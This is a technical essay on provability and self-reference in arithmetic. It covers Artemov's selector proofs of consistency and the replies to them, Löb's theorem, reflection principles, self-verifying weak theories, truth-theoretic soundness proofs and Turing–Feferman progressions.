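Artemov has argued since *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that PA proves its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's theorem but rejects the usual summary of it, that nobody can formalise a proof of a system's consistency within that system.

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, begins with the question of what it takes to prove a schema. One example is complete induction, which lets us conclude that ψ holds of every number if ψ(x) always follows from ψ holding of all smaller numbers. For any formula ψ, PA derives this from ordinary induction, applied to "ψ holds of every number below x". PA has no single sentence that covers all formulas ψ. Mathematicians nevertheless say that complete induction is provable in PA, and on Artemov's account they have in mind a method that produces a proof for each ψ and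 evidently always works. He turns this into a definition. A selector proof of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on consists of

- a selector, which is a function s, of the primitive recursive kind, that computes from n the code of a proof of φ(n), and
- a verifier, which is a proof in PA of "for every n, s(n) codes a proof of φ(n)".

The verifier specifies a proof of each instance, whereas the statement that φ(n) is provable means only that one exists. This rules out cases like T, which proves that many sentences have proofs when they have none. A finite check can settle whether s(n) codes a proof of φ(n), so if PA is consistent, a selector proof guarantees that each φ(n) is already a theorem of PA, and selector proofs add no new theorems.

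Artemov then argues that consistency is a schema. A derivation is a finite object and its code is an ordinary number, so PA is consistent if φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on all hold. Con(PA) also covers elements like c, which code no derivation. He calls it a "strengthening fallacy" to infer from the unprovability of Con(PA) that PA cannot prove the weaker schema. He also finds the two-part format in David Hilbert's programme of the 1920s, which called for an operation on derivations and a proof that it always succeeds.

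His selector uses partial truth definitions. Given a derivation D in PA, it finds an n large enough that the level-n truth definition covers every formula in D, then constructs a proof that all these formulas are true at level n. Since 0 = 1 is not true at level n, it does not occur in D. PA can verify that this construction works for every D.

### Objections and replies

Yong Cheng's survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) says that Artemov's work vindicates Hilbert's programme "to some extent". In a mailing-list discussion of the first version of Artemov's paper, Heck called a theory "Artemov consistent" if every φ(n) is provable in it. Heck agreed that PA proves this about itself, but considered the notion very weak. Artemov protested that his paper mentions the notion only to reject it. Heck (2019) replied in the same thread that the paper's only complaint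 about the notion was that it assumes the soundness of PA. Gadsby's later work suggests that this dispute matters little, because whenever PA proves that every φ(n) is provable, a search for the smallest proof serves as a selector, if we allow selectors to be any function that PA can prove always yields a value.

A more serious difficulty is that the two-case argument also yields a selector proof. The selector checks whether a given n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n does not, the selector returns the result of the check, and if n does, it returns a proof from the contradiction that n does not. Artemov grants that this proves the schema but denies that it proves consistency, because the selector would return a "fake" proof if n did code a contradiction. He therefore also requires that the selector come from a genuine informal proof of consistency.

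But no selector that PA can verify avoids this feature completely. The verifier covers every n, so if some n did code a contradiction, s(n) would prove a false statement. Artemov's 2024 selector uses the derivation D as part of the proof that D is free of contradictions. His selector does differ in the informal argument behind it, which appeals to the truth of the axioms that occur in D, but only people who already accept those axioms will find that argument persuasive.

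Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, tries to show that Con(PA) is too strong a formalisation of PA's consistency. Adding all the instances φ(n) to PA as axioms yields no new theorems, whereas adding Con(PA) gives a stronger theory. This is true, but the paper also uses a truth definition for simple sentences to formalise the claim that every instance holds, and PA proves the resulting sentence equivalent to Con(PA). So when a reasoner states in the language of arithmetic that all the instances hold, it states something PA cannot prove. The set of instances is weaker than Con(PA), but it is not itself a claim that they all hold.

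One can also object that every general statement of arithmetic, including "for every n, 0 + n = n" and the verifier itself, concerns elements like c in some models. Artemov can answer that proving a stronger claim than one needs does no harm, whereas failing to prove it shows nothing about the weaker claim. His standard also doesn't admit every true general statement, since Kurahashi and Sinclaire showed that PA has no selector proof that PA plus Con(PA) is consistent.

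The theory T shows why the reading of Con matters. Artemov extends his result to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, including T. By his standard, T proves its own consistency, but it also proves the negation of Con(T). On the usual reading of Con(T), T then proves both that it is consistent and that it is not. Artemov can reply that the negation of Con(T) does not mean that T is inconsistent, and that T is in fact consistent, as its selector proof indicates.

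In the latest exchange, from 2026, Grobner proves that every theory with enough arithmetic has a selector proof of its own consistency schema, and notes that much of the substance is already in Pavel Pudlák's 1986 work on the lengths of proofs. He thinks the result leaves Gödel's theorem untouched. A theory can verify a single algorithm that proves every instance, but Gödel's theorem blocks the step from this algorithm to the general sentence.

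In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) welcomes Grobner's paper as an extension of his framework to other theories, including set theory. He describes Grobner's selectors as working from the finite set of axioms that a derivation uses, but Grobner's proof uses the two-case selector, which Artemov rejects as "gerrymandered" elsewhere in his own paper. Artemov excludes that selector by an informal judgement, and he argues in defence that the usual view needs such a judgement too. Logicians set aside Rosser's provability formula because it does not express what they mean by provability. The comparison is fair but limited, because the judgement about Rosser's formula concerns what the formula means, while Artemov's concerns which proofs of an agreed schema are good enough. He adds that a selector proof never concludes "for every n, φ(n)", and so differs from the ω-rule, which infers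 a general statement from all its instances.

Both sides accept that PA does not prove Con(PA) and that it does prove that Artemov's selector always works. They disagree about whether to describe the second fact as "PA proves its own consistency", which is a question about meaning. The usual reading seems better to me for at least one purpose, because someone who asks whether PA is consistent wants to know whether any derivation at all ends in 0 = 1, and a selector proof establishes this only for derivations one at a time.

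Artemov's reading would not make the tempting argument work, because that argument needs the consistency of S to be something the reasoner accepts but S does not contain. If consistency is only the list of instances, S already contains every one of them, so a reasoner who accepts them all accepts nothing beyond S.

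## Löb's theorem: why a theory cannot affirm that whatever it proves is true

A reasoner confined to PA can know that every φ(n) has a proof and still be unable to conclude that every φ(n) is true. What it lacks is a way to get from "φ is provable" to φ without the proof itself. For a single sentence φ, this would be the conditional

if φ is provable in S, then φ.

The soundness schema of S consists of the conditionals "if S proves φ, then φ", one for each sentence φ. It is as close as the language of arithmetic comes to "everything S proves is true". S proves some of these conditionals. For example, it proves 2 + 2 = 4, so it also proves that if S proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that S proves the conditional only for sentences that it already proves. S therefore cannot prove the conditional for any sentence it leaves unsettled, even though it seems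 harmless to say that such a sentence is true if S proves it.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, traces the theorem to a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. H could apparently be true and provable, or false and unprovable. S proves "if H is provable, then H", so by Löb's theorem S proves H.

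### Three conditions on provability

Besides the diagonal lemma, the proof needs only three facts about Prov, called the derivability conditions. For all sentences φ and ψ:

- **D1.** If S proves φ, then S proves Prov(φ).
- **D2.** S proves: if Prov(if φ then ψ) and Prov(φ), then Prov(ψ).
- **D3.** S proves: if Prov(φ), then Prov(Prov(φ)).

Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, credits D1 and D2 to Hilbert and Paul Bernays, and D3 to Löb. All three hold if S contains PA and Prov has its standard definition.

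By D1, if S proves a sentence, S also proves that the sentence is provable in S. D2 expresses that a proof of "if φ then ψ", followed by a proof of φ, becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line.

D1 applies only when S proves φ, whereas D3 is a conditional that S itself proves for every sentence φ, even one that has no proof in S. Proving D3 requires formalising inside S the reasoning behind D1, namely that a check of any proof can itself be turned into a proof. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) describes D3 as an internal version of the theorem that true Σ₁ sentences are provable, and notes that it does not follow from D1.

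### The proof

Suppose S proves "if Prov(φ), then φ". Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is the code of a provable sentence, then φ" gives a sentence L such that

S proves: L if and only if (if Prov(L), then φ).

Each of the following lines is then a theorem of S.

1. *If Prov(φ), then φ.* This is the assumption.
2. *If L, then (if Prov(L), then φ).* This is one half of the equivalence.
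3. *Prov(if L, then (if Prov(L), then φ)).* Line 2 has a proof, so by D1 S proves that it has one.
4. *If Prov(L), then Prov(if Prov(L), then φ).* By D2, joining a proof of L to the proof of line 2 would give a proof of "if Prov(L), then φ".
5. *If Prov(L) and Prov(Prov(L)), then Prov(φ).* By D2 again, adding a proof of Prov(L) would give a proof of φ.
6. *If Prov(L), then Prov(Prov(L)).* This is D3: if L has a proof, then so does the statement that it has one.
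7. *If Prov(L), then Prov(φ).* Line 6 supplies the extra proof that line 5 requires, so a proof of L would be enough to get a proof of φ.
8. *If Prov(L), then φ.* Line 7 leads from Prov(L) to Prov(φ), and line 1 leads from there to φ.
9. *L.* Line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so the left-hand side follows.
10. *Prov(L).* Line 9 has a proof, so D1 applies.
11. *φ.* This follows from lines 8 and 10.

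The proof uses the assumption only in line 8. Curry's paradox, named after the logician Haskell Curry, is similar but uses truth instead of provability. It uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ". If we may always infer a sentence from the claim that it is true, and vice versa, similar steps prove any φ. With provability, the step from Prov(φ) to φ requires a separate proof in S for the φ in question. If S could prove that step for every φ, it would prove everything.

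### Gödel's theorem as a special case

Let φ be 0 = 1. Since S refutes 0 = 1, the conditional "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent in S to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is Con(S). If S proves Con(S), then by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. This is the second incompleteness theorem, which *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) derives the same way.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's, and deriving it this way may make it less surprising. Suppose S proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Adding ¬φ to S as an axiom gives a larger theory, which proves that φ is not provable in S. S proves φ exactly when adding ¬φ to S leads to a contradiction, so the larger theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and therefore S proves φ.

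If S is consistent, it cannot prove every instance of its soundness schema, because it cannot prove the instance for 0 = 1. The instances for unsettled sentences are no easier to prove. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A finite calculation can check each even number, so if PA is consistent and proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. PA can prove this conditional, but it can prove the version without the assumption that PA is consistent only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

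Things are different for a particular proof. Let t be a number. PA proves

if t codes a proof of φ, then φ.

For each particular number t, PA proves "if t codes a proof of φ, then φ". If t codes a proof of φ, then PA proves φ and hence the conditional. If it does not, PA can refute the "if" part by a finite check. Artemov calls this principle explicit reflection, and reports that Gödel suggested its provability in 1938 and that he and Strassen proved it independently in 1992. The general statement "for every t, if t codes a proof of φ, then φ" is equivalent to "if φ is provable, then φ". So, by Löb's theorem, for every sentence φ that PA does not prove, PA proves each instance of the general statement but not the statement itself.

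### Following a rule without having the conditional

Instead of the conditional, a reasoner might adopt a rule that lets it conclude φ once it has proved that φ is provable. Rohit Parikh introduced this rule in 1971. Suppose S is Σ₁-sound, meaning that every Σ₁ sentence provable in S is true. If S proves Prov(φ), which is a Σ₁ sentence, then Prov(φ) is true, so S already proves φ. The rule therefore adds no theorems to S, however often the reasoner uses it. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) states this result and notes that the rule can make proofs much shorter.

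Adding the whole schema of conditionals to S, in contrast, yields a theory that proves Con(S) and so, as *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) notes, is strictly stronger than S if S is consistent. If S is Σ₁-sound, none of the new theorems are Σ₁ sentences. *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (2023) cites a theorem of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that adding the schema preserves Σ₁-soundness. Every Σ₁ sentence that the larger theory proves is therefore true, and S already proves all true Σ₁ sentences.

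The rule is safe only because of Σ₁-soundness. Let T be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. T is consistent, but it proves that 0 = 1 is provable in T, so someone who starts from T and follows the rule will conclude that 0 = 1.

To prove "if A, then B", we normally assume A and derive B. Parikh's rule does not allow this, because it applies to Prov(φ) only once the reasoner has proved it, not when the reasoner supposes it. This restriction matters, as the model M shows. In M, PA's axioms hold, but so does "0 = 1 is provable in PA". Everything PA proves holds in M, so everything the rule adds to a PA proof holds there too. But 0 = 1 is false in M, so the conditional "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is also false there, and the reasoner can never derive it, however often it uses the rule.

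The conditional also helps when the rule does not apply. Weaver considers a machine that may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. We could program it to accept a proof of Prov(A) as well, which in effect gives it the rule. But it might prove "A or Prov(A)" without proving either part. For example, if A is Con(PA), PA proves "PA is consistent, or PA proves that it is consistent", since an inconsistent theory proves everything. If PA is sound, it proves neither part, so the rule never applies. With the conditional, Con(PA) follows from either part.

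*Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) states that PA does not prove that adding the rule leaves its theorems unchanged. Löb's theorem explains why. If PA proved this, it would prove "if Prov(0 = 1) is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable". This has the form "if S is provable, then S", where S is Prov(0 = 1), so by Löb's theorem PA would prove Prov(0 = 1), which is false if PA is consistent. A reasoner can therefore follow a rule that never leads it to a false conclusion without being able to prove this.

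A much stronger version of the rule, for general statements, lets the reasoner conclude "for every n, φ(n)" once it has proved "for every n, φ(n) is provable". PA proves that every statement of the form "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable, so this version yields Con(PA). According to *The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019), it is as strong as the full schema "for every n, if φ(n) is provable, then φ(n)". PA can carry out the argument for explicit reflection with variables in place of t and n, and so proves that every statement "if t codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)" is provable. The rule then yields "for all t and n, if t codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)", which is equivalent to the schema.

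### Theories that prove their own consistency

When the derivability conditions fail, a theory can sometimes prove its own consistency. PA does so when consistency is expressed with Rosser's provability formula, so this formula cannot satisfy all three conditions. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) mentions a version that satisfies D3, so that version must violate D2. S cannot rule out that the proofs of φ and of "if φ then ψ" both count under Rosser's definition, while the longer proof of ψ obtained by joining them does not count because it comes after a refutation of ψ.

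One can also keep the usual notion of proof and weaken the theory. The derivability conditions may fail for weak theories, but Gödel's theorem often still holds. Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, cites a result of Pudlák that no consistent theory containing Q proves its own consistency, provided a machine can list its axioms and Con is defined using Hilbert-style proofs. These are the usual sequences of formulas, with modus ponens as a rule. Under these conditions, a consistent theory that proves its own consistency must therefore lack something that Q has.

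The computer scientist Dan Willard has constructed such exceptions since 1993. His theories treat multiplication as a relation, "x times y is z", and do not prove that such a z exists for all x and y. An operation is total if it always yields a value. Results that Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, summarises show how much a consistent theory can prove total before self-verification fails:

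- Some theories that prove adding 1 and addition total, but not multiplication, prove their own consistency for proofs by semantic tableau.
- Some theories that do not even prove adding 1 total prove their own consistency for Hilbert-style proofs.
- No natural theory that proves adding 1 total proves its own consistency for Hilbert-style proofs. Here the theory must also prove that 0 is not a successor, that different numbers have different successors, and that addition and multiplication, treated as relations, obey their usual laws.
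- Most theories that prove adding 1, addition and multiplication all total cannot prove their own consistency even for tableaux.

A semantic tableau for ψ starts from ¬ψ and breaks formulas into their parts, branching where there are alternatives, until every branch contains both a sentence and its negation. Tableaux and Hilbert-style proofs establish the same theorems, but tableaux can be far longer because they lack modus ponens. A weak theory may therefore be unable to prove that consistency for tableaux implies consistency for Hilbert-style proofs.

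Willard's theories prove their own consistency in one step, from an axiom that he constructs much as in the diagonal lemma. Roughly, the axiom states that no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the other axioms together with this one. We can write such an axiom for PA too, but adding it produces an inconsistent theory, because that theory contains PA and proves its own consistency. It is harder to show that a weak theory remains consistent after we add such an axiom. Willard proves that his theories do if their other axioms are true, and that they can still contain translations of all of PA's theorems of the form "for every n, φ(n)" with a checkable φ.

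His informal explanation is based on how fast numbers grow. Starting from 2, ten squarings give a number with 1,025 binary digits, while ten doublings give one with only 12. Proofs of Gödel's theorem need a number large enough to encode its own definition. Repeated squaring produces such numbers in a few steps, but repeated doubling produces numbers too short to encode the steps that led to them.

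Small changes to the notion of proof can also make Gödel's theorem apply again. Suppose tableaux may use every sentence "φ or not φ" as an axiom. We can then split the tableau into a branch with φ and a branch with ¬φ, put a proof of "if φ then ψ" under φ, and put a proof of φ under ¬φ. This gives a proof of ψ that is hardly longer than the two separate proofs together, so it has the same effect as modus ponens. With this change, Willard's consistency axiom makes the theory inconsistent, even though tableaux still prove the same sentences from any given axioms. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (Willard 2013) describes an intermediate case. Tableaux can reuse theorems that have at most one block of unbounded quantifiers without causing a contradiction, but allowing two blocks does cause one in theories that prove addition total.

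Willard's self-referential axiom makes his theories look artificial. Pakhomov found a more natural example, a theory of sets that proves its own consistency for Hilbert-style proofs without any such axiom. For each number n it has an axiom that n exists, but it does not prove that every number has a successor. Every proof uses only finitely many axioms, and any finitely many of them are true in some finite structure, so no proof can reach a contradiction. The theory can formalise enough of this argument to prove its own consistency.

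Even these theories do not prove their own soundness. According to Willard, essentially no theory weaker than PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" for all φ of the form "for every n" followed by a checkable condition. He can extend his own theories to prove it for every φ that is checkable or Σ₁. For a general statement "for every u, θ(u)", where θ is at most Σ₁, they prove only that if the statement is provable, then for every x, θ(u) holds for all u below √x. In ordinary arithmetic this covers every u, since we can choose an x greater than u². But a theory that does not prove multiplication total cannot prove that such an x always exists.

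### Grounds that the theory does not contain

Löb's theorem concerns what S proves, and a reasoner may have reasons, not expressed in S, to accept the soundness schema. Willard gives an example in a footnote to his 2020 paper. PA cannot prove its own consistency or that of the self-verifying theory he builds from it. But people believe that PA is consistent, and from this they can conclude that his theory is consistent and proves its own consistency.

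Someone who accepts PA because its axioms are true of the natural numbers can also accept "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" for every φ. Löb's theorem allows this, but it implies that the person now accepts more than PA proves. If we add the new conditionals to PA, the theorem applies to the resulting theory, which does not prove its own soundness schema either. The person may have a reason to accept that schema too, perhaps the same one as before.

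A reasoner who accepts exactly the theorems of a consistent S therefore cannot take the tempting argument's step to "all members of S are true". A reasoner who does take it accepts more than S. Löb's theorem does not determine which kind a given reasoner is, or whether taking the step would be reasonable. Adding the soundness schema of T to T leads to a contradiction, because T already proves its own inconsistency. Accepting a theory's soundness schema therefore requires a reason to think the theory is right, and merely holding its axioms does not provide one.

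## Reflection principles: ways of saying that a theory is sound

Löb's theorem deals with one way of expressing that a theory is sound, the schema "if φ is provable in S, then φ". Logicians also use weaker and stronger ways, and call all of them reflection principles. The four standard ones are below, from weakest to strongest, with ∀ for "for every" and → for "if … then":

- Consistency, or Con(S): ¬Prov(0 = 1).
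- Local reflection: Prov(φ) → φ, for each sentence φ.
- Uniform reflection: ∀n (Prov(φ(n)) → φ(n)), for each formula φ(x).
- Global reflection: ∀x (Prov(x) → True(x)), where x ranges over codes of sentences.

Local reflection is the usual name for the soundness schema. Like uniform reflection, it is a schema with infinitely many instances. Global reflection is a single sentence, but it needs a predicate True(x), which arithmetic cannot define. In *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Halbach (2026) quotes Kreisel and Lévy, who introduced the schema in 1968 as a substitute for the single statement that S cannot formulate.

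### What separates the four

Con(S) amounts to soundness for statements of the form "for every n, φ(n)", where φ(n) can be checked for each n, because a consistent S proves no false statement of this form. It is therefore a reflection principle too, although it is not written, like the others, as an implication from the provability of a sentence to the sentence itself. *A classification of incompleteness statements* (Towsner and Walsh, 2024) restates Gödel's second theorem in terms of this kind of soundness.

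Local reflection is stronger than Con(S), and no single sentence of arithmetic can replace it. Suppose that S together with a sentence ψ proved every instance. One instance is "if S proves ¬ψ, then ¬ψ". Given ψ, this implies that S does not prove ¬ψ, so S plus ψ is consistent. S plus ψ would therefore prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. Taking Con(S) for ψ shows that S plus Con(S), if consistent, does not prove all of local reflection. The argument also covers uniform reflection, which includes local reflection as the case where φ does not mention n. So a reasoner who accepts either schema again accepts infinitely many statements that no single arithmetical sentence sums up.

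For a given formula φ(x), local reflection provides a separate conditional for each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, while uniform reflection covers them all in one sentence. Uniform reflection is strictly stronger, because S with uniform reflection proves that S with local reflection is consistent. Suppose S together with the instances of local reflection for sentences φ₁, …, φₖ led to a contradiction. Then S would prove that at least one of these sentences is provable in S but false. By uniform reflection, at least one of them really is provable in S. If S proves φ₁, for example, then it also proves that one of the other k − 1 sentences is provable but false. Repeating this step k times leaves no sentences, so S itself is inconsistent, which contradicts uniform reflection. The argument must cover lists of every length at once, so it needs reflection for a formula with a variable that stands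 for the list.

The strength of global reflection depends on the axioms for truth. If a reasoner assumes only that φ is true if and only if φ, separately for each arithmetical sentence φ, global reflection yields local reflection. If it assumes the same for formulas φ(n), with n as a variable, global reflection yields uniform reflection. Halbach's rule of thumb is that these simple axioms yield no more than those reflection principles. Axioms that specify how the truth of a sentence depends on the truth of its parts yield considerably more.

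### The formalised ω-rule

No finite proof can use the ω-rule, which infers a general statement from all its instances, but a finite proof can show that every instance is provable. The formalised ω-rule is accordingly the schema

if φ(n) is provable in S for every n, then φ(n) for every n.

Halbach credits Feferman with proving that, over PA, this schema is equivalent to uniform reflection. Uniform reflection implies the schema because, if every φ(n) is provable, it gives φ(n) for each n. The converse follows by the argument already given for the version of Parikh's rule that covers general statements.

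In some cases, PA proves that every instance of a general statement is provable but does not prove the statement itself. Uniform reflection for PA supplies exactly the missing step. With it, a reasoner can conclude that all the fragments PAₙ are consistent and that all Goodstein sequences reach 0.

Halbach remarks that uniform reflection is "not obviously a statement of soundness". Soundness concerns sentences, whereas uniform reflection moves from the provability of a sentence containing a numeral to a claim about the number itself. The difference is harmless if every number has a numeral, as in the ordinary natural numbers.

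### Uniform reflection as a form of induction

Elementary arithmetic, or EA, is a theory much weaker than PA that has exponentiation but allows induction only for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded. Frittaion (2022), in *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic*, notes that adding uniform reflection for EA to EA gives exactly PA. To obtain induction for a formula φ, consider the sentence

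if φ(0), and if φ(x) implies φ(x′) for every x, then φ(n).

For each particular n, this is provable by pure logic, using the second assumption n times. EA can prove that such a proof exists for every n. Uniform reflection then yields the sentence with "for every n" in front, which is induction for φ.

*Predicativity through transfinite reflection* reports Kreisel and Lévy's proof that adding uniform reflection to primitive recursive arithmetic yields all of PA. Tait identifies primitive recursive arithmetic with finitism, so anyone who defends his limit must deny that a finitist can accept uniform reflection for this theory.

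Adding uniform reflection to PA yields induction beyond the natural numbers. Ordinals continue the counting numbers into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and eventually ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The ordinal ε₀ is the first beyond all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

Arithmetic can represent the ordinals below ε₀ by code numbers and compare them by calculation. Transfinite induction up to ε₀ is then the schema

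if φ holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then φ holds of every ordinal below ε₀.

Kreisel and Lévy proved that PA with uniform reflection for PA has the same theorems as PA with this schema for all formulas φ.

In one direction the proof uses a result of Gerhard Gentzen, which *The implicit commitment for arithmetical theories and its semantic core* applies for this purpose. Gentzen showed that PA proves transfinite induction up to each single tower. To get from an ordinal α to ω^α for a formula φ, one uses induction up to α for a more complex formula, which states of x:

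for every y, if φ holds of all ordinals below y, then φ holds of all ordinals below y + ω^x.

Each further level of the tower requires another formula of this kind, with more quantifiers than the one before. PA can prove that for every height there is a PA proof of induction up to the tower of that height, but no single proof in PA covers all heights. Adding uniform reflection lets us conclude that induction holds up to every tower. Since every ordinal below ε₀ is below one of the towers, induction up to ε₀ follows.

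The converse is harder. Frittaion outlines a proof for theories of numbers and sets, following Kreisel and Lévy. One first turns a finite proof into an infinite one, replacing the induction axioms with the ω-rule. Then one removes all intermediate lemmas, so that every remaining formula is part of one in the last line. The resulting proof is much taller, but its height is still an ordinal below ε₀. Transfinite induction on the height shows that every line is true. Since the formulas have limited complexity, a partial truth definition is enough.

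Each round of reflection adds a definite amount of transfinite induction. Reflecting again on the new theory gives induction up to ε₁, the next ordinal after ε₀ that satisfies ω^ε = ε.

### Does the obvious proof of soundness work?

The natural informal argument for the consistency of the fragments PAₙ seems to apply to PA as a whole: the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so all the theorems are true. No partial truth definition covers all of PA, so we add a predicate True(x) to its language, with axioms that follow Tarski's account of truth:

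- An equation between two numerical expressions is true if and only if they have the same value.
- ¬φ is true if and only if φ is not true.
- "φ or ψ" is true if and only if φ is true or ψ is true, and similarly for "and".
- "There is an x such that φ(x)" is true if and only if φ(n) is true for some n, and similarly for "for every".

*The two halves of disjunctive correctness* (Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło, 2021) adds that replacing a numerical expression in a sentence with another of the same value does not change the sentence's truth. It distinguishes CT⁻, where the induction schema of PA covers only arithmetical formulas, from CT, where it also covers formulas that contain the truth predicate.

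CT can carry out the argument. The axioms of PA other than induction are true by the clauses above. For the induction axioms, applying induction to "φ(n) is true" shows that, for any formula φ, if φ(0) is true and φ(n′) is true whenever φ(n) is, then φ(n) is true for every n. Because φ is a variable, this proves all the induction axioms true at once. Modus ponens preserves truth, since ψ is true whenever φ and "if φ then ψ" are both true, and the other rules preserve truth similarly. Induction on k then shows that the first k lines of any proof are all true. This gives global reflection for PA, and since 0 = 1 is not true, Con(PA) follows.

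CT⁻, by contrast, is conservative over PA, meaning that it proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove. Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan essentially established this in 1981, and others later extended their proof to the version described here. As *Satisfaction classes with approximate disjunctive correctness* (2023) explains, they worked with countable models of PA that satisfy a technical richness condition. Such a model may contain extra elements that behave like codes of infinitely long sentences. In any such model, one can choose which sentences count as true, including those coded by the extra elements, so that all the clauses hold. If PA does not prove φ, then φ is false in some model of this kind. Adding a truth predicate does not change that, so CT⁻ does not prove φ either.

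A reasoner can therefore have a concept of truth that satisfies all of Tarski's clauses and still be unable to prove that PA is consistent. The missing step might be any of the three in the informal argument, and later results show which one.

It is not the truth of the axioms. As Enayat (2025), in *The Mostowski Bridge*, notes, CT⁻ remains conservative if we add the sentence "all induction axioms of PA are true". It is not the rules taken one at a time either, since CT⁻ proves that modus ponens always leads from true sentences to a true sentence. The strength comes from the last step, which extends this from one application of a rule to any number of them. Enayat collects the work of several logicians into what he calls the "Many Faces Theorem", according to which the following are equivalent, given CT⁻:

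- Induction holds for formulas that contain the truth predicate and have only bounded quantifiers.
- Every sentence that follows from true sentences by logic is true.
- Every sentence that follows from true sentences by propositional logic, without rules for quantifiers, is true.
- Every theorem of PA is true.
- Every true disjunction, of any finite length, has a true member.

"The first k lines are all true" is a bounded formula, so the informal proof needs only the induction in the first item. Any of the five statements is enough to prove Con(PA).

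CT⁻ proves the last item for disjunctions of each particular length, but not the general statement covering all lengths. For two sentences it follows from the clause for "or", for three we use the clause twice, and so on. Cieśliński and colleagues show that the converse, that a disjunction with a true member is true, is conservative. In 2021 they listed as open whether CT⁻ remains conservative when we add the axiom that all propositional tautologies are true.

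CT⁻ with any one of the five statements proves exactly the arithmetical theorems we get by starting from PA and adding uniform reflection any finite number of times. According to Enayat, Kotlarski claimed this result, but half of his proof had a gap, which Wcisło and Łełyk later filled. Global reflection with Tarski's clauses is thus much stronger than uniform reflection for PA, which is only the first of these additions.

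In theories other than PA, the strength may come from different assumptions. In set theory, the replacement schema plays a role similar to that of induction in PA. Enayat reports that the sentences "whatever follows logically from true sentences is true" and "all replacement axioms are true" are each conservative over ZF, the standard set theory without the axiom of choice. Together they prove that ZF is consistent. Assuming that the axioms are true therefore adds strength once we also assume that logical consequence preserves truth. Halbach adds that if a theory's axioms cannot be given by finitely many schemas, even full induction for truth may not show that they are all true.

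For PA, whether the informal proof succeeds depends on how the reasoner understands induction. If it accepts induction for every property of numbers, as in Koskensilta's reading, it can apply induction to truth and prove that PA is sound. If it accepts induction only for arithmetical formulas, it can know that all the axioms are true and that each use of modus ponens preserves truth, and still be unable to conclude that PA is sound. The informal proof gives such a reasoner no reason to accept soundness unless it first accepts more induction.

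### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

A reasoner who has added a reflection principle to PA can add one to the resulting theory, and so on. In 1939 Alan Turing extended this process past the finite stages. Stage 0 is PA, each stage α + 1 adds the reflection principle for stage α, and stage ω combines all the finite stages. The process then continues with stage ω + 1.

To write down a reflection principle for a stage, the reasoner needs an arithmetical formula that picks out that stage's axioms. For infinite stages, the formula depends on an ordinal notation, a program that describes how to reach the ordinal from smaller ones. Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, points out that stage ω + 1 already depends on which notation is chosen. Different programs can describe the same infinite series of stages, and the theory may be unable to prove that they do.

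Turing showed that for every true sentence "for every n, θ(n)" with a checkable θ, there is a notation for ω + 1 at which the progression proves the sentence. This seems to offer a way to prove Goldbach's conjecture, if it is true. The proof shows why it does not:

1. Write a program that lists the stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, to be combined into stage ω. Before listing stage n, it checks Goldbach's conjecture for all even numbers up to n.
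2. If the program finds a counterexample, it lists stage ω + 1 instead. This is the stage obtained by reflecting on the program's own output, so the construction uses self-reference, much as the diagonal lemma does.
3. With a counterexample, stage ω would contain stage ω + 1 and hence the statement of its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent.
4. Stage ω + 1 proves that stage ω is consistent. It can also carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves that there is no counterexample.

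If the conjecture is true, the program never finds a counterexample and lists only the ordinary finite stages. But to know this, the reasoner must already know that the conjecture is true. The proof uses the last consistency statement, but only to recover information already contained in the choice of program, though Walsh writes that it does not use the consistency statements at all. The reasoner has no ground for concluding that the notation is a good one, whereas an outsider who knows that Goldbach's conjecture is true can see that it is, much as Koskensilta could see that Weaver would accept every C(n).

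Turing conjectured that repeated local reflection would prove every true sentence of arithmetic. In 1962 Feferman refuted this but proved the corresponding claim for uniform reflection, with notations for ordinals below ω^(ω^(ω+1)). *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) describes how his proof uses reflection's connection with the ω-rule. Joseph Shoenfield had already proved that the ω-rule proves every true arithmetical sentence even if a computer must generate the premises, and Feferman simulated each use of the rule by repeated reflection.

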